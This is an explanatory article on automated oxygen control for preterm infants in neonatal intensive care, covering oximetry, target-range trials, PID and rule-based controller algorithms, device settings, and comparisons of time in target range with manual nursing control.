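# Human oversight of automated oxygen control and monitoring in neonatal intensive care

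## Why does a preterm infant's oxygen need constant adjustment?

Automated oxygen control is a function of some ventilators and other breathing-support devices for newborn infants. Software reads the infant's blood oxygen saturation from a sensor on the skin, then raises or lowers the oxygen in the breathing gas without waiting for a nurse. Neonatal intensive care units use it mainly for infants born many weeks early. Most units still leave the job to nurses. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* (2022) cites a survey of 192 British units in which only 19 used the automated function. Where a unit uses it, the nurse no longer adjusts the oxygen by hand but stays responsible for the infant and has to supervise a system the infant's life depends on.

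### Immature lungs and pauses in breathing

Pregnancy normally lasts about 40 weeks. Infants born before 28 weeks make up roughly 0.5% of births, or about 25,000 a year in Europe, according to *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)* (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019), the protocol for a large trial of automated control. Nearly all of them need extra oxygen and gentle pressure to keep their lungs open. The pressure comes from a ventilator through a tube in the windpipe or, non-invasively, through a mask or nasal prongs.

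SpO2 is the oxygen saturation of the blood, in per cent, as estimated by a skin sensor. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the infant breathes, from 0.21 (room air) to 1.0 (pure oxygen). Staff adjust FiO2 to control SpO2, which is difficult because SpO2 fluctuates in preterm infants.

A preterm infant's oxygen needs constant adjustment mainly because the brain circuits that drive breathing are immature, so the infant repeatedly stops breathing for short periods (apnoea). An adult can hold a breath for a while using the air left in the lungs, but a very preterm infant has little such reserve. *Oxidant Stress, Hyperoxia/Hypoxia and Neonatal Respiratory Disorders* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025) explains that parts of the infant's lungs collapse, the chest wall is too soft to hold them open, and the small blood volume carries little oxygen. A ventilator does not eliminate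 the problem, because ventilated infants also lose lung volume and some actively breathe out against the machine. In one cohort the paper cites, extremely preterm infants had up to 600 episodes of low oxygen in a single week, or about one every 17 minutes.

Hypoxaemia is too little oxygen in the blood, and hyperoxaemia is too much. Hyperoxaemia usually results from treatment, and Maiwald and colleagues attribute it mostly to inappropriate FiO2 settings. Typically, someone turns up the oxygen supply when the infant's blood oxygen dips, and the supply stays high after the infant starts breathing again.

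### What too little and too much oxygen do

Three diseases recur in this literature. Retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) is abnormal growth of blood vessels in the immature retina, and severe cases can cause blindness. Bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD) is a chronic lung disease. Clinicians usually diagnose it when an infant still needs oxygen or breathing support at 36 weeks' postmenstrual age (weeks of pregnancy plus weeks since birth). Necrotising enterocolitis (NEC) is a life-threatening disease in which bowel tissue becomes inflamed and dies.

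The evidence that excess oxygen harms the eye is fairly solid. Studies in the 1950s showed that unrestricted oxygen increased severe ROP. At least one small trial suggests that excess oxygen also harms the lung. In that trial, which Kaltsogianni and colleagues describe, 78 extremely preterm infants were resuscitated at birth with either 30% or 90% oxygen. BPD later developed in 15.4% of those given 30% oxygen and 31.7% of those given 90%.

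Evidence on low oxygen is largely observational. The best of it comes from later analyses of the Canadian Oxygen Trial, summarised in *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*. Infants who had spells below 80% SpO2 lasting at least a minute were 1.66 times as likely to die after 36 weeks or to have a major disability at 18 months. The tenth of infants with the most episodes had about 20 times the risk of severe BPD of the tenth with the fewest. Much of that difference could arise because infants with bad lungs desaturate more often. The figures are a good reason to want fewer episodes, but they cannot be used to estimate how much disease would be prevented by eliminating them.

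### What a pulse oximeter measures

Nearly everything that follows depends on the pulse oximeter, a sensor strapped to the preterm infant's hand or foot. It shines red and infrared light through the tissue. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the device computes SpO2 from the ratio of the two absorptions in the pulsing arterial blood. Unlike blood sampling, this is painless and continuous. Readings generally fall within 2 percentage points of the true arterial value, according to *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Almudares, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025). That is good accuracy, although a typical target range is only 4 or 5 points wide.

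A pulse oximeter is less accurate when blood flow to the hand or foot is poor and when saturation is low, so its accuracy drops when infants are sickest. Movement also corrupts the signal. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems in simulated critical neonatal conditions* notes that thick tissue and dark skin do too, because they let little light through.

Hyperoxaemia is hard to detect because once haemoglobin is almost fully loaded with oxygen, SpO2 can barely rise, while the pressure of oxygen dissolved in the blood can keep rising. A reading of 99% in an infant on extra oxygen may therefore mean that the infant's blood oxygen is slightly too high or far too high.

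The reading also depends on averaging time, the number of seconds of signal that the oximeter averages to produce each value. A short averaging time tracks the infant's saturation closely but lets brief dips and artefacts set off alarms. Many units therefore choose a longer one, but *Apnea of Prematurity and Oxidative Stress* notes that this can make a cluster of short dips look like one extended episode. A very short dip may not show up at all. Anyone comparing counts of hypoxaemic episodes between two units or devices needs to know the averaging time each one used.

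### Where the target ranges come from

A target range is the band of SpO2 that the clinician prescribes. For decades, neonatal units chose their ranges largely by habit. Between 2005 and 2014, five trial groups in the United States, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Australia tested two ranges, using near-identical designs so that they could pool the results. *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) is the pooled analysis and covers 4,965 infants born before 28 weeks. The investigators randomly assigned each infant, within a day of birth, to a target of 85 to 89% or 91 to 95%.

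The trials used altered oximeters to keep staff from knowing which group an infant was in. Every nurse aimed for 88 to 92% on the display. The true value was 3 points lower than the display in one group and 3 points higher in the other.

| Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% | Difference in percentage points, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or major disability by 18–24 months | 53.5% | 51.6% | +1.7 (−1.3 to 4.6) |
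| Death by 18–24 months | 19.9% | 17.1% | +2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Severe NEC | 9.2% | 6.9% | +2.3 (0.8 to 3.8) |
| ROP needing treatment | 10.9% | 14.9% | −4.0 (−6.1 to −2.0) |

The trials found no significant difference between the lower and higher oxygen targets in their main outcome, death or disability combined. But per 1,000 infants, the lower target was associated with about 28 more deaths, 23 more cases of severe bowel disease, and 40 fewer infants needing eye treatment. Rates of blindness did not differ. Given this trade-off, most clinicians would choose the higher range, and guidelines have done so. According to Almudares and colleagues, the American Academy of Pediatrics suggests 90 to 95%, and the European consensus guidelines recommend 90 to 94%.

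The mortality result is less secure than its place in guidelines might suggest. Askie and colleagues say that it would lose statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes they tested. Two of the trials also stopped early because of an interim finding on deaths, and stopping early in this way tends to exaggerate an effect. Partway through, investigators found a fault in the oximeters' calibration software. Skilled teams had been using that software every day in the trials that make up the field's largest body of evidence. Three of the five trials switched to a corrected version. The lower target raised the risk of death by 6% with the original software, which could easily be chance, and by 38% with the corrected software. The investigators have argued at length about what this difference means.

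A second complication, which bears directly on automation, is that the infants' actual saturations differed less between the groups than the investigators had planned, mainly because infants in the lower group ran higher than intended. The trials compared two instructions to nurses, who could carry them out only some of the time.

### Control by hand

*Narrative review of closed loop automated oxygen systems* (Stewart and MacVicar, 2022) outlines how nurses control oxygen manually. When an alarm sounds for low SpO2, the nurse first checks that the drop is real and that the sensor has not come loose, then turns up the oxygen. As the infant recovers, SpO2 rises above the target range, so the nurse has to come back and turn the oxygen down again, ideally in steps. In two small studies in the review, nurses changed FiO2 about 1.6 and 2.3 times an hour for infants on non-invasive support. An infant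 at the extreme end, with 600 episodes a week, would have three or four an hour, and responding properly to each would take at least two changes, a rate that no nurse with other work to do can sustain.

Infants often spend much of their time outside the target oxygen range. In *Achieved versus Intended Pulse Oximeter Saturation in Infants Born Less Than 28 Weeks' Gestation*, Hagadorn, Furey and colleagues (2006) recorded 84 infants at 14 centres for 72 hours in each of the first four weeks of life. The often-cited figure of 16 to 64% of the time in range comes from this study. The worst centre kept its infants within its own target range 16% of the time, and the best 64%. Infants spent 20 to 73% of the time above range. Some of the spread between centres reflects differences in their target ranges, which were set by local policy. One centre aimed for 85 to 98% and another for 88 to 92%, and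 centres with wider ranges tended to have better results.

In that study, oxygen saturation was within the target range for an average of 48% of the time, above it for 36% and below it for 16%, according to *Compliance in oxygen saturation targeting in preterm infants* (van Zanten, Tan and colleagues, 2015), a systematic review of 16 studies. A later study in the same review, of 45 infants with a narrow target of 88 to 92%, found a median of 31% of the time in range and 59% above it.

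Staff tolerate high oxygen readings more readily than low ones, so errors tend to be on the high side. This is understandable, because a low reading may mean that the infant has stopped breathing, while the damage from high oxygen goes unseen for weeks. Alarm settings show the same bias. In one study that van Zanten and colleagues review, the lower alarm limit (the SpO2 value at which the low alarm triggers) was correct in 91% of checks and the upper limit in only 23%. The incorrect upper limits were nearly always too high. In a second study, the upper limit was correct 80% of the time for infants enrolled in one of the oxygen trials and 29% of the time for other infants, which suggests that nurses could set it correctly when somebody was auditing.

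Lack of knowledge is part of the problem. In a survey of nurses at units with a written SpO2 policy, only 37% could state its limits. Training has had mixed results. One programme changed nothing, and after another, time in the target range fell slightly from 44.5% to 40.4%. However, *Improving manual oxygen titration in preterm infants by training and guideline implementation* reports that a single unit combined training with a written guideline and achieved gains comparable to those in studies of automated devices. The comparison was retrospective, and the unit expected to need repeated training to maintain the improvement.

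Staffing matters as well, though the evidence is thinner than its frequent citation implies. In *Nurse:patient ratio and achievement of oxygen saturation goals in premature infants*, Sink, Hope and Hagadorn (2011) matched staffing records to SpO2 data for 14 infants in one American unit, over 1,019 six-hour periods. As a nurse's load went from one infant to three or more, the share of time with too much oxygen rose from around half to 82%. (The review by van Zanten and colleagues gives the starting figure as 48% in one place and 56% in another.) After adjustment for other factors, the link held only for certain kinds of breathing support. In *Nurse:patient ratios influence the achievement of oxygen saturation targets in premature infants*, Petty (2012) points out that infants' oxygen needs change as they recover, so the drift in their readings may reflect recovery as much as staffing. Still,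 the task consists mostly of paying attention, so staffing probably makes some difference, and the study of 45 infants also found more time above 98% when a nurse had more than one infant.

### Closing the loop

Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator makes a change, which the sensor then picks up. With manual control, the oximeter is the sensor, and the nurse compares the reading with the target and adjusts the oxygen. In an automated system, software does both and can act dozens of times an hour, whereas a nurse may get tired or be called to another cot.

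People still have to oversee automated oxygen control, but "oversight" can refer to very little actual supervision. Meaningful human oversight requires a person with the information, time, skill and authority to notice a failure and correct it before it causes harm. For oxygen control, this consists of three tasks.

Clinicians choose the target saturation range, the alarm limits and, on devices that allow it, a ceiling and floor for FiO2. The software does not determine whether 90 to 94% is better than 91 to 95%, or how much oxygen is too much for a particular infant. If the target range is badly chosen, automated control will keep the infant in it far more consistently than a nurse could by hand.

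Automated control changes what the nurse has to watch. Nurses used to watch the infant's oxygen saturation (SpO2). When a controller holds SpO2 steady, the first sign that an infant is getting sicker may be a slow rise in the fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO2). Stewart and MacVicar warn that automation can hide early signs of illness in this way. The nurse also has to watch the sensor, because a controller acting on a false reading will give the wrong amount of oxygen.

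The third task is to intervene. The protocol by Maiwald and colleagues encourages staff to adjust FiO2 by hand whenever the automatic setting looks wrong, and tells them to change the controller's settings or suspend it if it makes oxygen levels swing back and forth. An infant who has stopped breathing may need a touch to start again, or breaths from the ventilator, rather than a change in oxygen. A controller that can only add oxygen will keep adding it until someone intervenes.

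## How does an automated controller set the oxygen?

An automated controller repeatedly runs the feedback loop of sensor, software and oxygen supply. Each stage adds some delay, and much of the engineering deals with that delay.

### From the sensor to the infant and back

The most detailed public account of such a loop is a patent, *Method, apparatus and system for automatically controlling inspired oxygen delivery* (Gale and Dargaville, 2021), which describes an algorithm developed at the University of Tasmania. SLE, a British ventilator manufacturer, sells a version of the algorithm as OxyGenie. Patents usually describe more options than any product contains, so SLE's 2019 user guide is better evidence of what a nurse will find at the cot.

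The control loop starts with an oximeter reading that is already slightly old. The blood under the sensor left the lungs some seconds before it was measured, and the oximeter then averages its measurements over a period that OxyGenie fixes at 2 to 4 seconds.

The software then judges whether to trust the reading. In the patent, a value of zero or a non-number counts as missing. A reading is suspect if the pulse waveform behind it does not look like a pulse. A suspect reading becomes invalid if either the oximeter's pulse rate differs from the heart monitor's by more than 30 beats a minute or the pulse signal is below 30% of that infant's best. A fall of more than 15 points in 5 seconds also counts as invalid if any one of those warning signs accompanies it. These tests are sensible, but a real collapse can also produce a steep fall and a weak pulse. The tests also do not check directly for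 a reading that has frozen at a normal-looking value, a fault that has occurred in practice.

If the reading passes, the algorithm calculates a new FiO2, which OxyGenie can do every second. In the patent's stand-alone version, a small motor turns the dial on an air-oxygen blender. Plottier, Wheeler and colleagues (2017) tested the algorithm on infants using a device of this kind, with a modified blender, in *Clinical evaluation of a novel adaptive algorithm for automated control*. In the commercial version, the ventilator mixes the gases. The patent also includes an oxygen analyser downstream. If the measured oxygen differs from the ordered level by more than 2 percentage points, an alarm sounds, and at 10 points the system switches to manual control. The patent's example allows 5 seconds for the new mixture to flow through the tubing.

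The slowest stage is inside the infant, where the oxygen has to reach open parts of the lung, cross into the blood and travel to the sensor. Altogether, half a minute or more can pass before SpO2 shows the full effect of a change in FiO2. A controller that kept adding oxygen until the reading recovered would have added too much by then.

### Three families of algorithm

Salverda, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *Automated oxygen control in preterm infants, how does it work*, sort the commercial devices by three concepts: rule-based, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) and adaptive. (Dargaville, one of the patent's inventors, is also an author of this review, and the University of Tasmania has a licensing agreement with SLE.)

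Rule-based controllers use if-then rules to step FiO2 up or down. According to *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*, the inputs to these rules are the gap between the desired and actual SpO2, how fast SpO2 is changing, and whether that change is speeding up or slowing down.

*Evaluation of the impact of oximeter averaging times on automated FiO2 control* (Janota, Dornakova and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, PRICO, a rule-based system on the Fabian ventilator. PRICO reads SpO2 every second but normally changes FiO2 only every 30 seconds. When SpO2 is inside the target range, it changes FiO2 by 1 percentage point to bring SpO2 towards the midpoint. When SpO2 is outside the range, it changes FiO2 by 1 to 10 points, with the size set by a proprietary formula from the predicted response to oxygen. It also makes an immediate change when SpO2 first leaves the range, then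 restarts the 30-second clock. It would therefore make about three changes during a one-minute desaturation, while the OxyGenie controller could make sixty.

PID controllers replace the list of rules with one equation, explained below. Industry uses PID control widely, for instance to hold a temperature or flow rate steady.

Adaptive controllers adjust their response to suit the infant. A purely adaptive controller keeps a mathematical model of how the infant's saturation responds to oxygen and corrects the model as readings come in. More often, adaptation is added to one of the other two designs, so the three types overlap.

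The classification below mostly follows Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough (2025), in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*.

| Controller | Ventilator or device | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| CLAC | Leoni plus | Rule-based |
| PRICO | Fabian | Rule-based |
| CLiO2 | AVEA | Rule-based, with adaptation |
| SPO2C | Sophie | PID |
| OxyGenie | SLE6000 | PID, with adaptation |
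| IntellO2 | Vapotherm Precision Flow | Adaptive |

These labels are only a rough guide. Kaltsogianni and colleagues list the AVEA system as "rule-based, adaptive" in some rows and "adaptive" in another. Two controllers in the same family can behave quite differently, depending on how often they adjust the oxygen and by how much. The choice of design matters to the infant. Salverda, Cramer and colleagues compared OxyGenie with CLiO2 and found that OxyGenie kept SpO2 in range more effectively.

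### The PID formula and a worked desaturation

A PID controller starts from the error, *e*, which is the current SpO2 minus the target. In the Tasmanian algorithm the target is the midpoint of the prescribed range, so with a range of 91 to 95% and a reading of 87%, *e* is 87 − 93 = −6. The controller then calculates:

ΔFiO2 = (Kp × *e*) + (Ki × ∫*e* dt) + (Kd × d*e*/dt)

FiO2 = reference FiO2 + ΔFiO2

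The reference FiO2 is the infant's current baseline oxygen need. ΔFiO2 is the temporary change from that baseline, expressed here in percentage points of oxygen (1 point is 0.01 of FiO2). Kp, Ki and Kd are the gains, fixed multipliers that weight each term. All three are negative because a low SpO2 gives a negative error, which must lead to more oxygen.

The proportional term, Kp × *e*, depends on how far SpO2 currently is from the target. It responds immediately and falls to zero when SpO2 reaches the midpoint of the target range.

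The integral term, Ki × ∫*e* dt, adds up the error second by second, so it depends on how far SpO2 has been from the target and for how long. If the first increase in oxygen is not enough, this term keeps growing until SpO2 returns to the target. Without it, a controller could leave SpO2 permanently a little below target.

The derivative term, Kd × d*e*/dt, depends on how fast SpO2 is changing, which the algorithm estimates from the last 5 seconds. It adds oxygen when SpO2 starts to fall, before the error is large, and reduces it as SpO2 rises.

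The example below uses the starting gains that Gale and Dargaville give (Kp = −1, Ki = −0.0125 and Kd = −1). These are illustrative, and the commercial product may use others. The SpO2 readings are invented. The infant has a reference FiO2 of 0.40 and a steady SpO2 of 93%, then stops breathing. SpO2 drops by 1 point a second to 87% and stays there for a minute. Breathing resumes, and SpO2 rises by 1 point a second, passes the midpoint and levels off at 97%.

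| Moment | SpO2 | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Total change | FiO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dip | 93% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| After falling for 6 seconds | 87% | +6.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +7.3 | 0.47 |
| After another 60 seconds at 87% | 87% | +6.0 | +4.8 | 0 | +10.8 | 0.51 |
| Rising through the midpoint | 93% | 0 | +5.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 | 0.44 |
| 5 seconds after levelling off | 97% | −4.0 | +4.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.41 |

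In the second row, almost all the extra oxygen comes from the proportional term, which multiplies the 6-point shortfall from the target by a gain of 1. The integral term is tiny at first because the errors add up to only −21. After a minute at 87%, they add up to −381, and multiplying that sum by −0.0125 gives an integral term of 4.8 points.

The last two rows show the weakness of the plain formula. When SpO2 is back at exactly 93%, the infant is still getting 4 points more oxygen than before the dip. At 97%, which is above the target range, FiO2 is still slightly above baseline because the proportional term lowers it by 4 points, but the integral left over from the dip raises it by more.

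The gains strongly affect how much the controller changes the oxygen. The patent allows Ki to start anywhere from −0.005 to −0.25. At −0.25, the same minute at 87% would add 95 points of oxygen, which is more than the blender could supply. The algorithm therefore caps the change, and in OxyGenie the ceiling is 40 points above the reference.

### Why equal steps in SpO2 are not equal steps in oxygen

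The same change in SpO2 can correspond to very different changes in the pressure of dissolved oxygen in an infant's blood. On the steep part of the curve that relates saturation to oxygen pressure, 1 point of SpO2 corresponds to a change of only 1 or 2 mm Hg. Near the top, 1 point can correspond to more than 20 mm Hg. The plain formula does not account for this difference and treats a reading 4 points too high as equal and opposite to one 4 points too low.

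The relation between SpO2 and FiO2 has the same shape. Extra oxygen raises SpO2 sharply on the steep part of the curve and hardly at all near the top. The relation also depends on the state of the lungs. Some blood may pass through the lungs without picking up any oxygen, which doctors call a shunt. Raising FiO2 does little for that blood because the gas never reaches it. A higher FiO2 helps more in parts of the lung that receive too little fresh gas for the blood flowing through them. The mix of these problems varies between preterm infants and changes over time.

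Gale and Dargaville correct for the shape of the curve by giving more weight to errors on the high side. While the integral term is still raising oxygen and SpO2 is above the midpoint, the algorithm multiplies each new error before adding it to the total. The multiplier is 2.2 at 95%, 4.4 at 97%, 7.9 at 98%, 20.1 at 99% and 50 at 100%. In the worked example, if SpO2 stayed at 97%, the leftover integral would take about 21 seconds to clear with the multipliers, compared with just over 90 seconds with the plain formula. Five seconds after SpO2 levelled off, FiO2 would be 0.39, just below baseline, instead of 0.41.

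The algorithm also stops adding up positive errors when the infant is breathing room air. An infant breathing 21% oxygen can safely have an SpO2 of 99%, and the controller cannot lower the oxygen any further. If it kept adding up these errors, it would have to offset the accumulated total before the integral term could help with the next dip in SpO2.

The controller also adjusts for the severity of lung disease. Sicker lungs respond less to a given rise in FiO2, so the controller described in the patent multiplies Kp by a factor that increases with the reference FiO2, from about 0.5 for an infant in room air to 1.0 at 0.40 and 1.5 at 0.60. At a reading of 87%, the proportional term would add 3 points of oxygen for the infant in room air and 9 for the infant at 0.60. SLE's guide confirms that OxyGenie takes the reference FiO2 into account for this reason, but it does not list the multipliers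 or the scaling, so the figures here are from the patent.

When SpO2 is within the target range, the controller described in the patent weakens the proportional term, multiplying it by a quarter when SpO2 is 1 point from the midpoint and by a half when it is 2 points away. Clinicians accept any value in the range, so there is little reason to aim for the exact midpoint.

### Averaging time and the choice of sensor

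A controller can only be as good as its readings, and two ordinary choices about the oximeter change what the controller does.

Janota and colleagues tested the effect of oximeter averaging time on the PRICO system in a Prague unit. They switched the oximeters of 10 infants between averaging times of 2 to 4, 10 and 16 seconds every 12 hours, in random order, for up to 30 days per infant. The share of time in the target range was practically the same at each setting (67%, 67% and 68%), but infants spent less time at the extremes with the longest setting than with the shortest. Time below 80% SpO2 was 4.5% with the longest and 6.5% with the shortest, and time above 98% was 0.9% and 1.8%.

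This is slightly surprising, since a faster signal ought to help a controller. Some of the difference must be arithmetic, because averaging over a longer period flattens short dips. Janota and colleagues argue that arithmetic alone can't explain it, because the changes in Prague were 5 to 10 times as large as those an earlier group found by recalculating existing recordings with longer averaging times. They suspect an interaction with PRICO's predictive formula, but admit that the earlier recordings may not be comparable.

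The study measured each setting using readings already averaged at that setting, with no separate oximeter on a constant setting as a reference, so it cannot show how much less time the infants really spent at the extremes. The unit still changed its default to 10 seconds, which seems reasonable because time in range did not get worse. The finding applies only to PRICO, and OxyGenie users cannot choose this setting.

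The type of sensor may matter more. In *Randomised crossover study on pulse oximeter readings from different sensors* (Maiwald, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), 24 very preterm infants wore three types of Masimo sensor at once, each on a different limb. The investigators rotated the sensors every two hours to cancel out differences between limbs. The newer Red Diamond sensor read 1.8 percentage points lower on average than the older LNCS (92.2% against 94.0%), and lower in every infant. The third type, which was like LNCS but could transmit wirelessly, read only 0.5 points higher than LNCS.

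When a sensor reads low, the controller gives more oxygen. If a unit replaced the older sensor with Red Diamond and left the target range unchanged, the software would keep every infant's oxygen saturation roughly 2 points higher than before. Maiwald and colleagues compare this to moving the target from 90–95% to 92–97%. The hidden shift of 1.8 points is large compared with the difference in the five trials behind today's target ranges, which all used the older sensor and achieved saturations only 2.8 points apart between their two groups.

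The extra oxygen is an inference, however, because staff or software controlled FiO2 from the older sensor throughout the study. The study also had no arterial blood samples to show which sensor was right, but Masimo states that the newer one is more accurate. Either way, a nurse would not see the change on the screen, because SpO2 would read 93%, in the middle of the range, and the controller would appear to be working perfectly. OxyGenie accepts the older sensors and, with an adaptor cable, the newer ones.

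### What the clinician sets

The clinician's most important setting is the target range, and some devices offer more choice than others. OxyGenie offers four ranges: 90–94%, 91–95% (the default), 92–96% and 94–98%. SLE states that clinicians should not use OxyGenie for an infant who needs any other range. The Prague unit prescribes 88–92% for infants under 29 weeks' postmenstrual age, which it can set on PRICO but not on OxyGenie. *Automated FiO2-SpO2 control system in Neonates requiring respiratory support* (Wilinska, Bachman and colleagues, 2014) compared a routine range of 87–93% with a narrower one of 90–93% on CLiO2.

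The clinician also sets the controller's starting point. SLE tells staff to adjust the oxygen by hand until SpO2 is in range before switching OxyGenie on. The FiO2 at that moment, which cannot exceed 0.60, becomes the first Reference O2. The software then recalculates it every 30 minutes from the previous hour's data.

Automated controllers differ in whether staff can set a maximum FiO2. On OxyGenie, staff can set a high-FiO2 alarm, which defaults to 0.60, but the controller can keep raising the oxygen past it. The actual ceiling is the Reference O2 plus 40 percentage points, which the software sets automatically. For an infant with a reference of 0.30, that allows up to 0.70. Another controller, SPOC, gained a user-adjustable maximum when its algorithm was revised, according to the trial registration *Automatic Oxygen Control (SPOC) in Preterm Infants* (2018). Anyone moving between units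 would need to know which kind of limit the ventilator has.

When OxyGenie reaches its ceiling and SpO2 is still low, it displays a message and the low-SpO2 alarm sounds. SLE tells staff to then reassess the infant for problems such as a collapsed lung or a misplaced breathing tube. If the infant will need more oxygen for some time, the nurse has to switch the controller off, enter a new FiO2 and switch it back on. If the need is brief, such as after suctioning the airway, the nurse can set the oxygen by hand, but the controller takes over again after 30 seconds.

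OxyGenie automatically sets the SpO2 alarm limits 1 percentage point outside the target range, and staff can change both the limits and the alarm delay. Staff can also use the Reference O2 on the display to spot a slow rise in oxygen need, which a steady SpO2 can hide.

### When the signal drops out

A controller without a valid reading must still set the oxygen, and no setting is safe in every case. A low setting is dangerous if the infant has stopped breathing, and a high setting is dangerous if the infant has just recovered.

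If PRICO loses the signal, the ventilator returns to manual control at a backup FiO2 that the clinician chose in advance. Automatic control resumes when the signal returns or when staff reactivate the controller. A preset backup level is easy to understand and check, but one chosen days ago may no longer suit the infant.

OxyGenie has no separate backup setting. For the first 60 seconds without a valid signal it delivers the last FiO2. What it does next depends on the last valid reading:

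- If SpO2 was in range, FiO2 stays where it was.
- If SpO2 was above range and FiO2 was more than 10 points above the reference, FiO2 drifts down towards the reference.
- If SpO2 was below range and FiO2 was more than 5 points below the reference, FiO2 drifts up towards it.

Suppose the signal in the worked example had failed at the end of the minute at 87%, with FiO2 at 0.51. SpO2 was below range and FiO2 was 11 points above the reference. None of the guide's conditions for a change applies, so FiO2 would presumably stay at 0.51 even after the infant recovered. The patent includes a simpler option for long signal losses, which is to move FiO2 towards the reference whatever the last reading was. SLE's rule protects an infant who is still short of oxygen, but it gives too much oxygen to one who is not. The rule also relies on a nurse responding to the sensor alarm and reattaching the sensor.

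In the Prague study, automatic control was off for a median of about 3 minutes in every 12 hours. The infants were mostly on non-invasive support and were at least two weeks old when they joined. The figure may be higher in sicker infants.

If a nurse disconnects the infant from the ventilator for suctioning and the sensor still works, OxyGenie keeps adjusting FiO2 as usual from the SpO2 it receives.

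### Are these controllers AI?

The controllers in the table above are not artificial intelligence in the sense most engineers now use the term. Engineers usually mean machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that people wrote. None of the published descriptions of these controllers shows that kind of training.

CLAC and PRICO follow fixed rules. PRICO stands for Predictive Intelligent Control of Oxygenation, but an ordinary formula can make predictions, and nothing in the published account suggests that the system learns. SPO2C uses a PID equation. CLiO2, OxyGenie and IntellO2 adapt to the infant. SLE describes OxyGenie as adapting by recalculating the reference from the last hour's data by a set method. The patent adds another fixed procedure, which raises or lowers Kp by 5 or 10% every half hour, depending on whether the infant's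 oxygen level has been too low or too high for more of the time.

The line between these controllers and AI is not sharp. People chose the equation and the limits for Gale and Dargaville's controller, but its range of gains came from simulations that used data from preterm infants. The patent also mentions neural networks, trained on recordings of good and bad signals, as a possible way to check the oximeter's waveform. SLE's guide does not describe this feature in OxyGenie. Another controller, the Automixer, used fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with degrees of truth (SpO2 is "rather low"). Many textbooks count fuzzy logic as an early form of AI. A broad enough definition of AI could include all of these products, though legal definitions are a separate question.

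Some of the field's own developers evidently thought automated control needed further development. The editorial *Automated oxygen control in the preterm infant* (Dargaville, Franz and colleagues, 2019) has the subtitle "automation yes, but we need intelligence".

Fixed rules make oversight easier because an engineer with access to the code can trace any change in FiO2 to the readings that caused it. Hospital staff generally lack that access. Janota and colleagues had 15 PRICO systems, three years of routine use before their study, and 272 days of recordings. They found that averaging time affected the results, but they could only speculate about why because the formula is proprietary.

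## Does a controller hold oxygen in range better than nurses do?

Nearly every trial has shown that controllers keep infants in the target range for more of the day than nurses do under ordinary working conditions. It is much less clear whether a controller would also do better than a nurse who has one infant and no other task, because few researchers have compared the two.

### The average gain

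*Automated oxygen delivery for preterm infants with breathing difficulties* is a 2023 systematic review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 18 randomised trials with 457 infants. Eleven of the trials, with 284 infants, had usable data comparing automated control with routine manual control. On average, automated control increased time in the target range by 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 11.7 to 15.4), or about three and a quarter hours a day. Cochrane rates its certainty in this finding as moderate, the second-highest of four grades.

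The trial results vary widely around that average. In the review, I², the share of the variation between trial results that chance does not explain, was 80%. The trials used different devices, target ranges and staffing, so a unit that buys a controller could see a gain well above or below 13.5 points.

Sixteen of the 18 studies were crossover trials, in which each infant receives both treatments in random order. Comparing each infant with itself removes many of the differences between infants, so a trial can detect an effect with only one or two dozen of them. But the design works only if the infant's condition stays about the same throughout and the effects of the first treatment don't carry over into the second. Researchers can check these assumptions by reporting the results of each period separately. Because only two of the 16 did, Cochrane rates most of the trials at high risk of bias.

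### Trials lasting a day or less

The largest trial in the review, by van Kaam and colleagues (2015), tested CLiO2 in 80 infants, with 24 hours of automated and 24 hours of manual control for each. It first randomly assigned each infant to one of two target ranges. Kaltsogianni and colleagues report that infants with a target range of 89 to 93% were within it 62% of the time under CLiO2 and 54% under manual control. With a range of 91 to 95%, the figures were 62% and 58%. Both gains are well below the pooled average.

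The first clinical test of the Tasmanian algorithm that became OxyGenie produced a much bigger gain. Plottier and colleagues gave 20 infants four hours of automated control between two four-hour periods of manual control. Time in range was 81% under the algorithm and 56% under manual control, and every infant did better with the algorithm. The trial is weaker evidence because all the infants had the treatments in the same order (some reviews wrongly list it as randomised) and because the target was 91 to 95% for the algorithm but 90 to 94% for the nurses. A later study of an updated version, in 35 infants, used a single target range and a full day of automated control. Time in range was 81% under automated control and 58% under manual control, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

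PRICO did nearly as well in the TarOx study, described in *Performance and safety of the PRICO closed-loop oxygen saturation targeting system* (Wilinska, Bachman and colleagues, 2024). In five units, 39 infants spent 24 hours under each kind of control, in random order. Their oxygen saturation was in range 74% of the time with PRICO and 51% without it.

The table shows these results alongside three others from the review by Kaltsogianni and colleagues. Some figures are means and others are medians. In several of the trials, a reading above the range counts as on target when the infant is breathing room air.

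| Controller (year of trial) | Infants | Time under automated control | Target range | In range, automated | In range, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAC (2014) | 34 | 24 hours | Differed by centre | 71% | 61% |
| CLiO2 (2015), lower range | 80 in both ranges together | 24 hours | 89–93% | 62% | 54% |
| CLiO2 (2015), higher range | 80 in both ranges together | 24 hours | 91–95% | 62% | 58% |
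| CLiO2 (2015), separate trial | 15 | 24 hours | 88–96% | 76% | 69% |
| OxyGenie algorithm (2017) | 20 | 4 hours | 91–95% (manual 90–94%) | 81% | 56% |
| SPO2C (2019) | 12 | 24 hours | 88–96% | 78% | 69% |
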